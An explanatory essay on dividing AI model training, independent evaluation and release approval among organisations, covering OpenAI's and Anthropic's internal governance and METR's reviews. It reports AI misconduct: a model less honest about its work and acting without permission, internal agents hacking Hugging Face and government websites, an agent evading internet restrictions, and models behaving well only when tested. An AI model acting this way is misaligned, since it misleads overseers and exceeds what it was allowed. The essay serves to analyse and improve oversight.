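# Separating AI model training, independent evaluation and release approval among different organisations

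## The three roles and the reasons to divide them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at the time. Before anyone outside the company that builds it can use it, someone has to train it, test it and approve its release. The companies that build these models usually do all three themselves. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and some of the companies' leaders have argued about whether to divide these roles among different organisations that can check one another.

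The developer is the organisation that trains a model and holds its weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone running the model needs them. Evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. An evaluator is independent if the developer neither owns nor directs it. Release approval is the decision to let people outside the developer use the model.

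### A sequence of decisions

In practice the three roles break up into a longer series of decisions. Avin's 2023 flow chart, *AI Regulation*, sets out one possible series, with an outside party involved at most steps. A developer that wants to train a large new model first classifies it by the risk of its expected capabilities. The scheme exempts low-risk models, requires permission for high-risk ones (for example a licence from a national regulator) and makes training very-high-risk ones a serious crime. Once it has permission, the developer trains a minimal version, submits it to a third-party evaluator and logs it with the regulator. It then trains larger versions and submits saved copies along the way. Development stops if the model shows unexpected risky behaviour at any of these points. Before release, the model goes through red-teaming (experts deliberately trying to draw out harmful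 behaviour), a public consultation and a judgement on whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

Developers still make most of these decisions alone. They choose when to start a training run and how large to make it. They also choose when to start using the model in their own work, which they may do before releasing it or without releasing it at all. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) suggested that even this internal use might need testing first, because a model that helps write a company's code could insert subtle vulnerabilities into it.

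Developers share less control over evaluation than it appears. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), they largely control what gets tested, who does the testing, who pays, what the public learns and how to interpret the results. Outside evaluators typically take part because a developer has invited or hired them. Safety frameworks, the rules developers publish for judging severe risks, leave developers much discretion over whether to use outside evaluators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one under which the developer "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs an extra signal about how close a model has come to a dangerous capability.

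As for release, the developer normally decides. The main exceptions involve governments, chiefly China's and, during 2026, that of the United States.

### Separation of duties

Accountants' standard answer to this sort of arrangement is called separation (or segregation) of duties. A clerk who can approve a payment, send the money and enter it in the books can steal and hide the theft alone. If different people do those jobs, the clerk needs an accomplice.

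US federal agencies follow *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), issued by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. A 2024 draft, *Federal Internal Control Standards*, lists the duties to keep apart: authorising, recording and reviewing a transaction, and handling the assets involved. The final text applies the same idea to new computer systems, and suggests separating responsibility for designing, testing and implementing them so that no individual controls every critical stage. These stages closely match training, evaluating and releasing an AI model.

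GAO also acknowledges that, although separation makes it harder for managers to override a control, two people acting together can still defeat it, and an office with too few staff to separate duties needs another safeguard. Both limits apply to AI, where few people can test a frontier model well and many of them know each other.

The analogy with accounting is looser in two other ways. Accounting divides duties among people in one organisation who answer to the same management, whereas the AI proposals divide them among separate organisations. A payment can also be checked against an invoice, but deciding whether a model is "safe enough to release" requires judgement under heavy uncertainty, so two honest reviewers can disagree and have no record that would settle the question.

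Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, makes the most absolute case for separation. Sawaf argues that a football team officiating at its own match is not refereeing at all, because refereeing requires authority that comes from someone other than the players, and that the same is true of licensing, auditing and governing. This seems right about release approval but too strong about testing. A developer that tests its own model honestly does learn what the model can do, although it cannot produce a verdict that outsiders have good reason to trust.

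### Advice, publicity and stop authority

The effect of giving a role to an outside organisation depends largely on what that organisation can do about a bad result. An evaluator with an advisory role reports the result to the developer, which may ignore it. An evaluator with the right to publish can also make the result public. An organisation with stop authority can prevent or halt training, internal use or release, even if the developer objects.

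Publicity can put pressure on a developer, but only through other people, such as customers who leave, investors who worry and legislators who call hearings. Their reactions take time, and some decisions are made before those reactions have any effect. Once a developer has put a model's weights on the internet, for example, criticism cannot bring them back. Publicity also has less effect if the developer holds a redaction right, which lets it remove passages from the evaluator's report.

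*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and finds no structure that connects them. It says that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. It reserves the word "control" for cases where identifiable people can still change the outcome and are held accountable if they don't try. By that standard, most of what the industry calls independent oversight is only advice, some of it public.

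### From 2023 to the present

In February 2023, *Data-Centric Governance* made an early call for separation by proposing independent "evaluation authorities". One reason was that a firm in a hurry to capture a market will pressure its own testers to certify too soon. The other reason is more particular to AI. A well-designed car crash test is hard to cheat, but a developer can often get a high score on an AI test simply by training the model on the test questions, so someone other than the developer has to hold them.

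That May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* described three sources of evidence that should inform decisions about a model: the developer's own evaluations, research by outsiders with access to the model, and formal audits by independent bodies. It added that in a mature system a risky training run might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator. An outside team, ARC Evals, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release.

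OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing to the US Senate in the same month. Asked on 16 May 2023 what he would do, he called for a "new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reported. The agency could also revoke licences. Two years later, according to Fortune (2025), he was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

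*Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) sets out what outside scrutiny needs to be meaningful. Testers must have real experience with the newest models, enough access to try many kinds of misuse, and enough time and money. Their results must reach the public or a regulator. The paper warns that a shallow audit, done without enough time and money, gives false assurance, which is arguably worse than no audit.

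Few outside organisations could have evaluated advanced AI models in September 2023. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) listed the six outside evaluators they knew of at the time. Only one had publicly known developers as partners. They proposed a consortium of developers and evaluators to coordinate the testing, partly because they thought the existing evaluators were too few, too similar and not independent enough.

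Three years on, contracts and laws are beginning to provide for outside evaluation, but mostly not for outside approval. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies. Kalkar and colleagues also count four US states that passed laws on the subject in 2026. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, California will designate qualified verifiers without obliging anyone to use them, Connecticut is running a pilot, and Virginia has commissioned a study. As Kalkar and colleagues describe them, none of these schemes lets an outsider decide whether to release a model.

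### An invented example: incentives

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that releasing a model earns its developer $2bn and is worth $4bn to society, including the developer's share, but carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1,000bn. The developer would bear only $50bn of that cost, because a company cannot lose more than it has.

- For the developer, release is worth 2 − (0.01 × 50) = **+$1.5bn**.
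- For society, it is worth 4 − (0.01 × 1,000) = **−$6bn**.

So the developer releases the model, even though society would have been better off if it hadn't. More generally, release is worthwhile for the developer if the chance of disaster is below 2/50, or 4%, but worthwhile for society only if the chance is below 4/1,000, or 0.4%. When the chance is between those two figures, the developer's interest in releasing the model conflicts with society's interest.

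Nobody in this example lies or makes a mistake. The developer already knows about the 1%, so a better evaluation would not change the outcome. An approver with different stakes would change it, as would a rule, such as liability or compulsory insurance, that puts more of the loss on the developer. Real developers also care about things other than money, which probably narrows the gap, but competition can widen it again if each developer expects a rival to release a similar model anyway.

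An approver that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for benefits can reject a model that should be released. Suppose a safer model has the same benefits and a 0.1% chance of the same disaster. Releasing it is worth 4 − (0.001 × 1,000) = +$3bn to society, so it should go ahead. The approver refuses because it counts the benefits as zero and any risk as a reason against release. Even an approver that weighs blame only ten times as heavily as credit would reject this model, because the highest risk it would accept is 0.04% instead of 0.4%.

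Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the danger to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing sick patients. They suggest judging decision-makers by the evidence and reasoning available at the time rather than by the outcome. This helps when a decision ends badly, but it does less about refusals, because the benefits of an unreleased model are invisible and nobody investigates them.

### An invented example: errors

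Separation can also help when everyone's motives are good, because a second tester may catch what the first misses. It helps less if both tend to miss the same things.

Suppose that each of two testers misses a certain danger 30% of the time, and that an alarm from either is enough to hold the model back. Write *p* for the miss rate and *ρ* for the correlation between their errors, which runs here from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (they always fail together). Then

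**P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)**

The formula rearranges the definition of correlation. With *p* = 0.3, *p*² is 0.09 and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.21. If the testers' errors are independent, both miss the danger 9% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 19.5% of the time (0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21). At a correlation of 1, both miss it 30% of the time, which is no better than using one tester.

There are good reasons to expect correlation well above zero. The developer may show both testers the same things, and one tester may borrow tests that the other invented. Kalkar and colleagues report a concern that outside evaluators and developers' staff share social circles and schools of thought about AI risk, to the point of an ideological "monoculture". The model can also be the common cause, because if it detects that it is being tested and behaves well only during the test, it may mislead every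 tester who relies on observing its behaviour.

A weaker tester can be the better addition if its errors are independent of the first tester's. One that misses half of all dangers brings the joint miss rate down to 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%, compared with 19.5% for a more skilled tester with correlated errors. Warnings help only if somebody acts on them. With two independent testers who each miss 30% of dangers, the outsider alone catches the danger in 21% of cases. If the developer ignores half of those warnings, 9% + 10.5% = 19.5% of dangers get through. That is the same share as with an outside tester who can always stop the release but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the developer's.

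Using two testers also increases false alarms. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, there is a 19% chance that at least one will flag it.

### Who should write the tests

The people who design an evaluation need not be the people who run it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of assigning the design work. The comparison includes government institutes such as the UK's AI Safety Institute.

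| Who designs the test | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute alone | Independence, secrecy, access to classified information | Expensive, does little to build up other evaluators |
| A government institute with contracted experts | Specialist knowledge, easier oversight, access to classified information | Expensive, needs coordination |
| Third parties with grants | Replication, room for experiment | Weaker quality control and public accountability |
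| The developer | High expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest, weaker quality control |

They choose among these in two steps. They first ask who is capable, which depends on expertise in the risk and in the testing method, security clearance, access to the model and money. They then ask which of the capable candidates would be quickest, which are independent enough given how much the risk matters, and whether a public body could tell if the resulting test didn't work.

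Thurnherr and colleagues reach different answers in two of their cases. They assign government the job of designing tests for whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because designers may need classified data and deep access to the model. Testing whether a model helps a novice with biology that is already public requires subject knowledge but no secrets, so they would fund several outside groups to design those tests, and perhaps also require developers to produce tests that others can verify. The choice depends largely on how easily others can detect a bad test. When a test is easy to check, a developer's conflict of interest matters less, and the argument for separation is weaker.

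### Objections

The people who know a model best work for the company that built it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* held that there is "no substitute" for internal evaluation, because insiders understand the design and have deeper access. This is a decisive argument against taking testing away from developers, but few proposals do that. Most add an external check to the internal one. The harder form of the objection is about where to find outside evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers a blanket ban on evaluators with past ties to developers impractical and undesirable. It asks instead for editorial control, disclosure of conflicts, no significant commercial ties and no payment that depends on the result. That is probably the realistic approach, though evaluators hired from developers, despite their expertise, are more likely to make the same mistakes as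 developers.

Delay also has a cost, which the invented model can help estimate. If its $4bn of benefits arrives evenly over a year, and a month of review loses a month of benefits, the review costs society about $330m. That is small compared with the 1% model's expected loss of $10bn. For the 0.1% model, with an expected loss of $1bn, the review is worth its cost only if it removes at least a third of the risk. Delay also seems worse to a developer whose rivals face no review, which is a reason to apply the same rule to all of them. Testing at checkpoints during training, as in Avin's scheme, would move some of the waiting to a stage when it doesn't delay a launch.

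Dividing the roles can also leave no one accountable when something goes wrong. After an accident, the developer can point to the evaluator's clean report, the evaluator can say that it tested only what it was shown, and the approver can say that it relied on both. Each may also work less carefully because it relies on the others, and the arithmetic above assumes that this does not happen. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to own each consequential decision, with a record of who challenged it and what came of the challenge. This seems compatible with separate organisations, but separation alone does not ensure it.

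Finally, whoever can stop a release holds a great deal of power. An approver could favour one company, serve the political interests of the government of the day, or fall under the influence of the companies it checks (known as capture). Thurnherr and colleagues worry that government institutes could become a "single point of failure" if their budgets shrink, and would like more evaluators with varied funding. This works for testing, where more independent opinions help, but is harder to apply to approval, where someone has to make the final decision. A government that approves releases may also depend on the same developers for its own operations, and sometimes for investment returns and tax revenue. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that there is no final answer to who supervises the supervisor, and concentrate on who pays, appoints and can dismiss it.

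## One company in all three roles: OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic train their own models, run most of the tests on them and decide when to release them. Each has built checks into that process, including committees, a designated safety officer and, at Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Both also use outside evaluators, who can advise and publish but do not decide on releases. On paper, some of the internal checks can stop a release. Events since 2022 give some idea of how these checks work in practice, though most of the evidence concerns OpenAI.

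### How OpenAI decides

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties precautions to what a model can do. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in a dangerous field such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

OpenAI staff test the model and write two reports, one on its capabilities and one on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reviews both. The group then estimates the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy the model, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

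The Advisory Group only advises, and its members work for the management they advise, so any real power to overrule management lies with the board committee. Altman sat on that committee until September 2024, when OpenAI made it independent of management and gave it authority to delay launches over safety concerns. Peters reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that the committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and that its other members at the time were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

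A company can take back a power that it has given to its own committee. This became harder in October 2025. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit). Delaware's statement of no objection and California's memorandum of understanding record what OpenAI promised in return:

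- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- It can require safeguards and can halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, whose meetings the chair may observe.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

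This is real stop authority, and two state governments have an interest in preserving it, but it still falls short of an outside check. When the agreements took effect, the two boards shared nearly all their members. The committee can also act only on what it learns from the company's managers, who brief it, or from staff who speak up.

In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written incident summary. This may bring the work closer to the people who train the models. It also leaves no single team with the work as its main job, and a team leader with a product deadline may now be responsible for some of it.

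The framework also leaves a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, complained that its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". In August 2026 OpenAI was still applying this framework but planned to revise it.

### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's procedure centres on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

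The one exception involves what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds little danger because rival models are already dangerous. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. This is a sensible place for a veto, since pointing to what rivals do is the excuse most likely to wear down a company's standards. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose decision might need approval, also makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so has a large say in whether approval is required.

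The exception matters more since February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. Earlier versions committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. It has kept a list of measures it plans to take whatever others do, and moved the more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. It still promises to delay if it has clear evidence of a lead over everyone else, or strong evidence that all its main rivals have contained the risk and it has not. A personal post on the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, even if readers had the impression that they could not be changed.

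At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no vote on these changes.

Outside review mostly comes after the decision. Anthropic must commission a review if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. The Trust can also request a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewer. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Their verdict can therefore arrive about five weeks after the directors see the report. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier. A separate annual review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but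 not whether its decisions were good.

Staff are another check. At least 200 employees must see the full report, and anyone can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy. If the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it. Two hundred informed employees are difficult to mislead, and they can resign or go to the press, but they cannot stop a release.

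### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form allows directors to balance the public interest against profit but does not make them answerable to the public. Anthropic's founders thought this was not enough, and the Trust is meant to add some of the missing accountability. It has places for five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security.

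The main power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, which it can do because it holds a special class of share. It had filled only one of five board seats by late 2023, but its appointees became a majority when Anthropic added Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Narasimhan also serves on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The seven founders control most of the votes on other shareholder matters.

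The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson said so in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in 2023, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported that the company's 2026 prospectus gives the Trust no direct power to do it either. To stop a release that management wanted, the trustees would usually have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. That process could work against a long pattern of recklessness, but it seems too slow to stop a launch that is only days away.

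| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Staff | Staff, with outsiders where appropriate |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who draft the Risk Report |
| Who decides | Senior management | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who oversees | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Board and Trust, which management informs afterwards |
| Who can overrule | The same committee, which can halt a release | The board; the Trust only where marginal risk plays a major role |

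On paper, then, OpenAI has the stronger veto over a single release and Anthropic has the more independent body choosing its directors.

### GPT-4 in India, 2022

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had set up a joint deployment safety board to review new models before release, but this check failed in an early case. According to a June 2024 report in The New York Times, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had heard that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that contained the unreleased GPT-4, without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the trial used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that small tests had mixed in results from an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

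Microsoft already had the model, so it could run the trial without anyone's approval. The safety board had authority over releases but could not physically prevent them, and nobody asked it to review the trial. Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to stop the wider launch once it found out. No serious harm from the trial is known, and a small test is not the same as a full release, but the board existed to review this sort of decision.

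An approval requirement works better if the model cannot go online for the public until the approver acts, for example because the approver holds one of the keys needed to launch it. Neither company's published framework gives its oversight body such a key.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman, 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had lost its confidence. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, an arrangement Altman had helped design to protect the company from commercial pressure. He returned five days later, after Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, had pressed for his return, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

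The dispute doesn't directly show what would happen if a board blocked a model's release, because it wasn't about a particular release. It was partly about what the board had been told. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a 2024 interview that Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which made it nearly impossible to tell how well they worked. If that is right, the board had lost its ability to check those processes some time before it tried to use its authority to stop.

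The reversal shows that a board's legal power has little effect when everyone the company needs opposes its use. The directors could remove Altman, but they could not make the staff stay or the investors keep funding the company. A board that blocked a lucrative model might face the same pressure, although it would have a clearer reason to give staff and the public than the directors gave in 2023. A regulator would be in a stronger position because the company's employees do not work for it and so cannot threaten to leave it.

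Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who talked to Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that it could. Anthropic's design makes a sudden dismissal less likely because the trustees act through directors who also have duties to shareholders. These extra steps protect the company from an ill-judged dismissal, but they also slow down a justified one.

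### GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, according to Reuters in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it had become worse in two ways, in an interview that appears in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools and services even if this might be unsafe.

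Internal control worked here. OpenAI's own researchers found the problem before the public used the model, and the company gave up a launch the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. Insiders were also well placed to interpret the result. Jain said that a model that stays strictly within its instructions may also give up too easily when a task gets difficult. Judging that trade-off requires close knowledge of how the model and its predecessor behave.

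It is less clear how much we can learn from the episode about harder cases. Customers don't want an agent to lie about its work or exceed its instructions, so these faults would have hurt sales as well as safety. The troubling case is one where the developer gains by releasing a risky model, like the hypothetical one with a 1% risk of disaster. Public attention was also unusually high after a summer of accidents. Mint attributes the decision to the company without specifying whether the Safety Advisory Group, management or the board committee made the final decision.

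A larger gap is that release approval, however strict, could not have prevented many of the known incidents, because they involved models that OpenAI never meant to release. Earlier that summer, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a cybersecurity test. The Australian government and the United Nations later discovered that OpenAI's agents had used similar, less extensive techniques on their websites. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar", according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026).

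OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. The company had also concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so it tightened monitoring of the model's tool use. It did this voluntarily, although the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches.

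These measures did not prevent another lapse. In September, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI had also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring did not cover every training run in which models used tools. The company was willing to stop its own work, but mostly after something had gone wrong.

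### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic has had no public test as dramatic as these. The closest is its Risk Report of August 2026, for which it asked its own model, Claude, to comment and then published the criticisms. Claude called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had removed all details of an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment (how far it behaves as its developer intends). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the decision to raise the stated level of risk "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

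Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time, but it published the report anyway. This is more candid than most companies are about their own disputes. But Claude is not an independent evaluator, because Anthropic trains it, chooses what it sees and decides what to do with its comments.

Anthropic also disclosed in the report that some evaluations had leaked into training data. This can happen more easily when the developer holds the test questions. Anthropic found this leak itself, but outsiders have no easy way to know how many others it missed.

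Like OpenAI's accidents, the report raises questions about models that the public cannot use. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it covers an unreleased model, Model 2, that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The company may therefore use such a model for a month or more before outsiders can read about its risks.

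### How the frameworks score

In December 2025 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared the safety frameworks of twelve developers. Its authors, from the research organisation SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. The authors gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores so that others could check their judgement.

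Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A developer that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap was widest for governance, where the median was 20% and such a developer would have scored 75%. This is a little surprising, because governance needs the least new science. Any company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks.

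Scores for independent oversight were especially low. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and three others scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. The study also found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or had a veto.

The study measures what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do, and it mainly credits the presence of a commitment rather than its quality. Anthropic's 75%, for example, gives the company credit for having a Responsible Scaling Officer with defined duties, but that officer is an employee who shares the decision with the chief executive. One of the study's authors also helped devise the standard that the criteria came from, and Anthropic's score predates the 2026 rewrite of its policy. A low score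 for a written framework is still informative, because outsiders can hold a developer only to what it has promised.

The law gives those promises a little force. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1m for each violation of a developer's own framework. For the hypothetical model whose release was worth $2bn to its developer, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.05% of that gain. It is also unclear what counts as a violation, and a developer can avoid one by writing a vaguer framework.

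### The case for internal control

The strongest argument for leaving the decision inside the company is probably speed. Some agents can break into another company's systems in an afternoon, so someone on site must be able to stop them. Under the monitoring rules OpenAI described in August, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes straight to its safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An outside regulator could do this only by keeping its own staff in the building around the clock.

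The next advantage is the company's knowledge, and the Astra decision is evidence for it. But that knowledge helps only if it reaches the people who decide. In India, nobody asked the joint safety board before the trial began. In 2023, if Toner is right, the directors were getting inaccurate accounts of the processes they were supposed to oversee. Both are failures of internal control that better-informed researchers lower in the organisation would not have fixed.

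Internal control can also make responsibility clear. Anthropic names two officers who decide, which comes close to the single accountable person that Rosenbacke and colleagues want for each consequential decision. OpenAI's framework is vaguer and assigns the decision to "leadership". After an accident, the public could know whom to blame at Anthropic, but blame is a weak deterrent if the company would bear only a small part of the loss.

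None of this requires the same company to have the last word on release. A developer could keep its power to pause a model within 30 minutes while someone else held the power to refuse a launch, since a runaway agent must be stopped quickly but a launch can usually wait a few weeks. The episodes since 2022 support this division fairly well. The companies' staff have been good at finding faults and quick to pause once alarmed, while the bodies overseeing them have struggled to get information or enforce their decisions.

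Anthropic itself favours something similar in the long run. Its policy describes the best arrangement as one in which third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

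## METR's reviews of Anthropic from inside the company

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the closest thing Anthropic has to such a third party. It used to be called ARC Evals, the team that tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release. In October 2025 METR was commenting on drafts that Anthropic sent it. A year later six METR staff had desks and computers at Anthropic. METR's access and freedom to publish grew a great deal in that time, but it still had no authority over what Anthropic trains, uses or releases.

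### METR's money and staff

Donors, including foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, pay for almost all of METR's work. METR also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from people who work at frontier developers. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71m in the six months to August 2026.

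AI companies give METR access to their models and a large supply of free tokens (the units in which they measure use). A developer's main hold over METR is probably access rather than money, because METR could buy tokens for a public model but could not buy access to an unreleased model or to the people who trained it.

METR's website lists about 25 technical staff for all its research and all the developers it works with, and they cannot freely discuss what they find. METR (2026) describes a confidentiality policy with six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved learn about a developer's unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. This protects the developer's secrets but leaves few colleagues who can check a finding before publication.

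METR also helped develop the idea behind safety frameworks, that developers should strengthen safeguards as the measured capabilities of their models grow. So when METR judges whether Anthropic has followed its framework, it uses an approach it helped create. Its judgements may still be right, but an evaluator from another field might question METR's assumptions.

### The May 2026 review

METR's first reviews of Anthropic covered the risk of sabotage, in which a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared its report with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and thought it presented its evidence clearly for the most part (METR, 2026).

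The third review, published on 8 May 2026, was much more critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about automated research. The worry is that AI doing research by itself could produce dangerous technology faster than anyone can prepare for it. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so these could no longer show what it could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

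METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises this survey in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. People who put the chance at 1% would therefore have given the same answer as people who put it at 45%, and that difference matters a lot if the subject is a catastrophe. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

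Five of the 16 participants at first chose something higher than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and afterwards reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Following up only on the alarming answers biases the result towards lower risk, because mistakes that understate the risk go uncorrected. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also pointed out that staff were told in the survey's introduction that their answers would help to rule a higher risk level in or out. METR's own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had also made it doubt that people can judge such effects well.

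METR's other objections concerned Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as biology, without arguing that AI would automate AI research first. It also assumed that anything short of full automation was safe. METR replied that if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even with people still choosing the direction. Six months later, this point was the main subject of METR's dispute with Anthropic.

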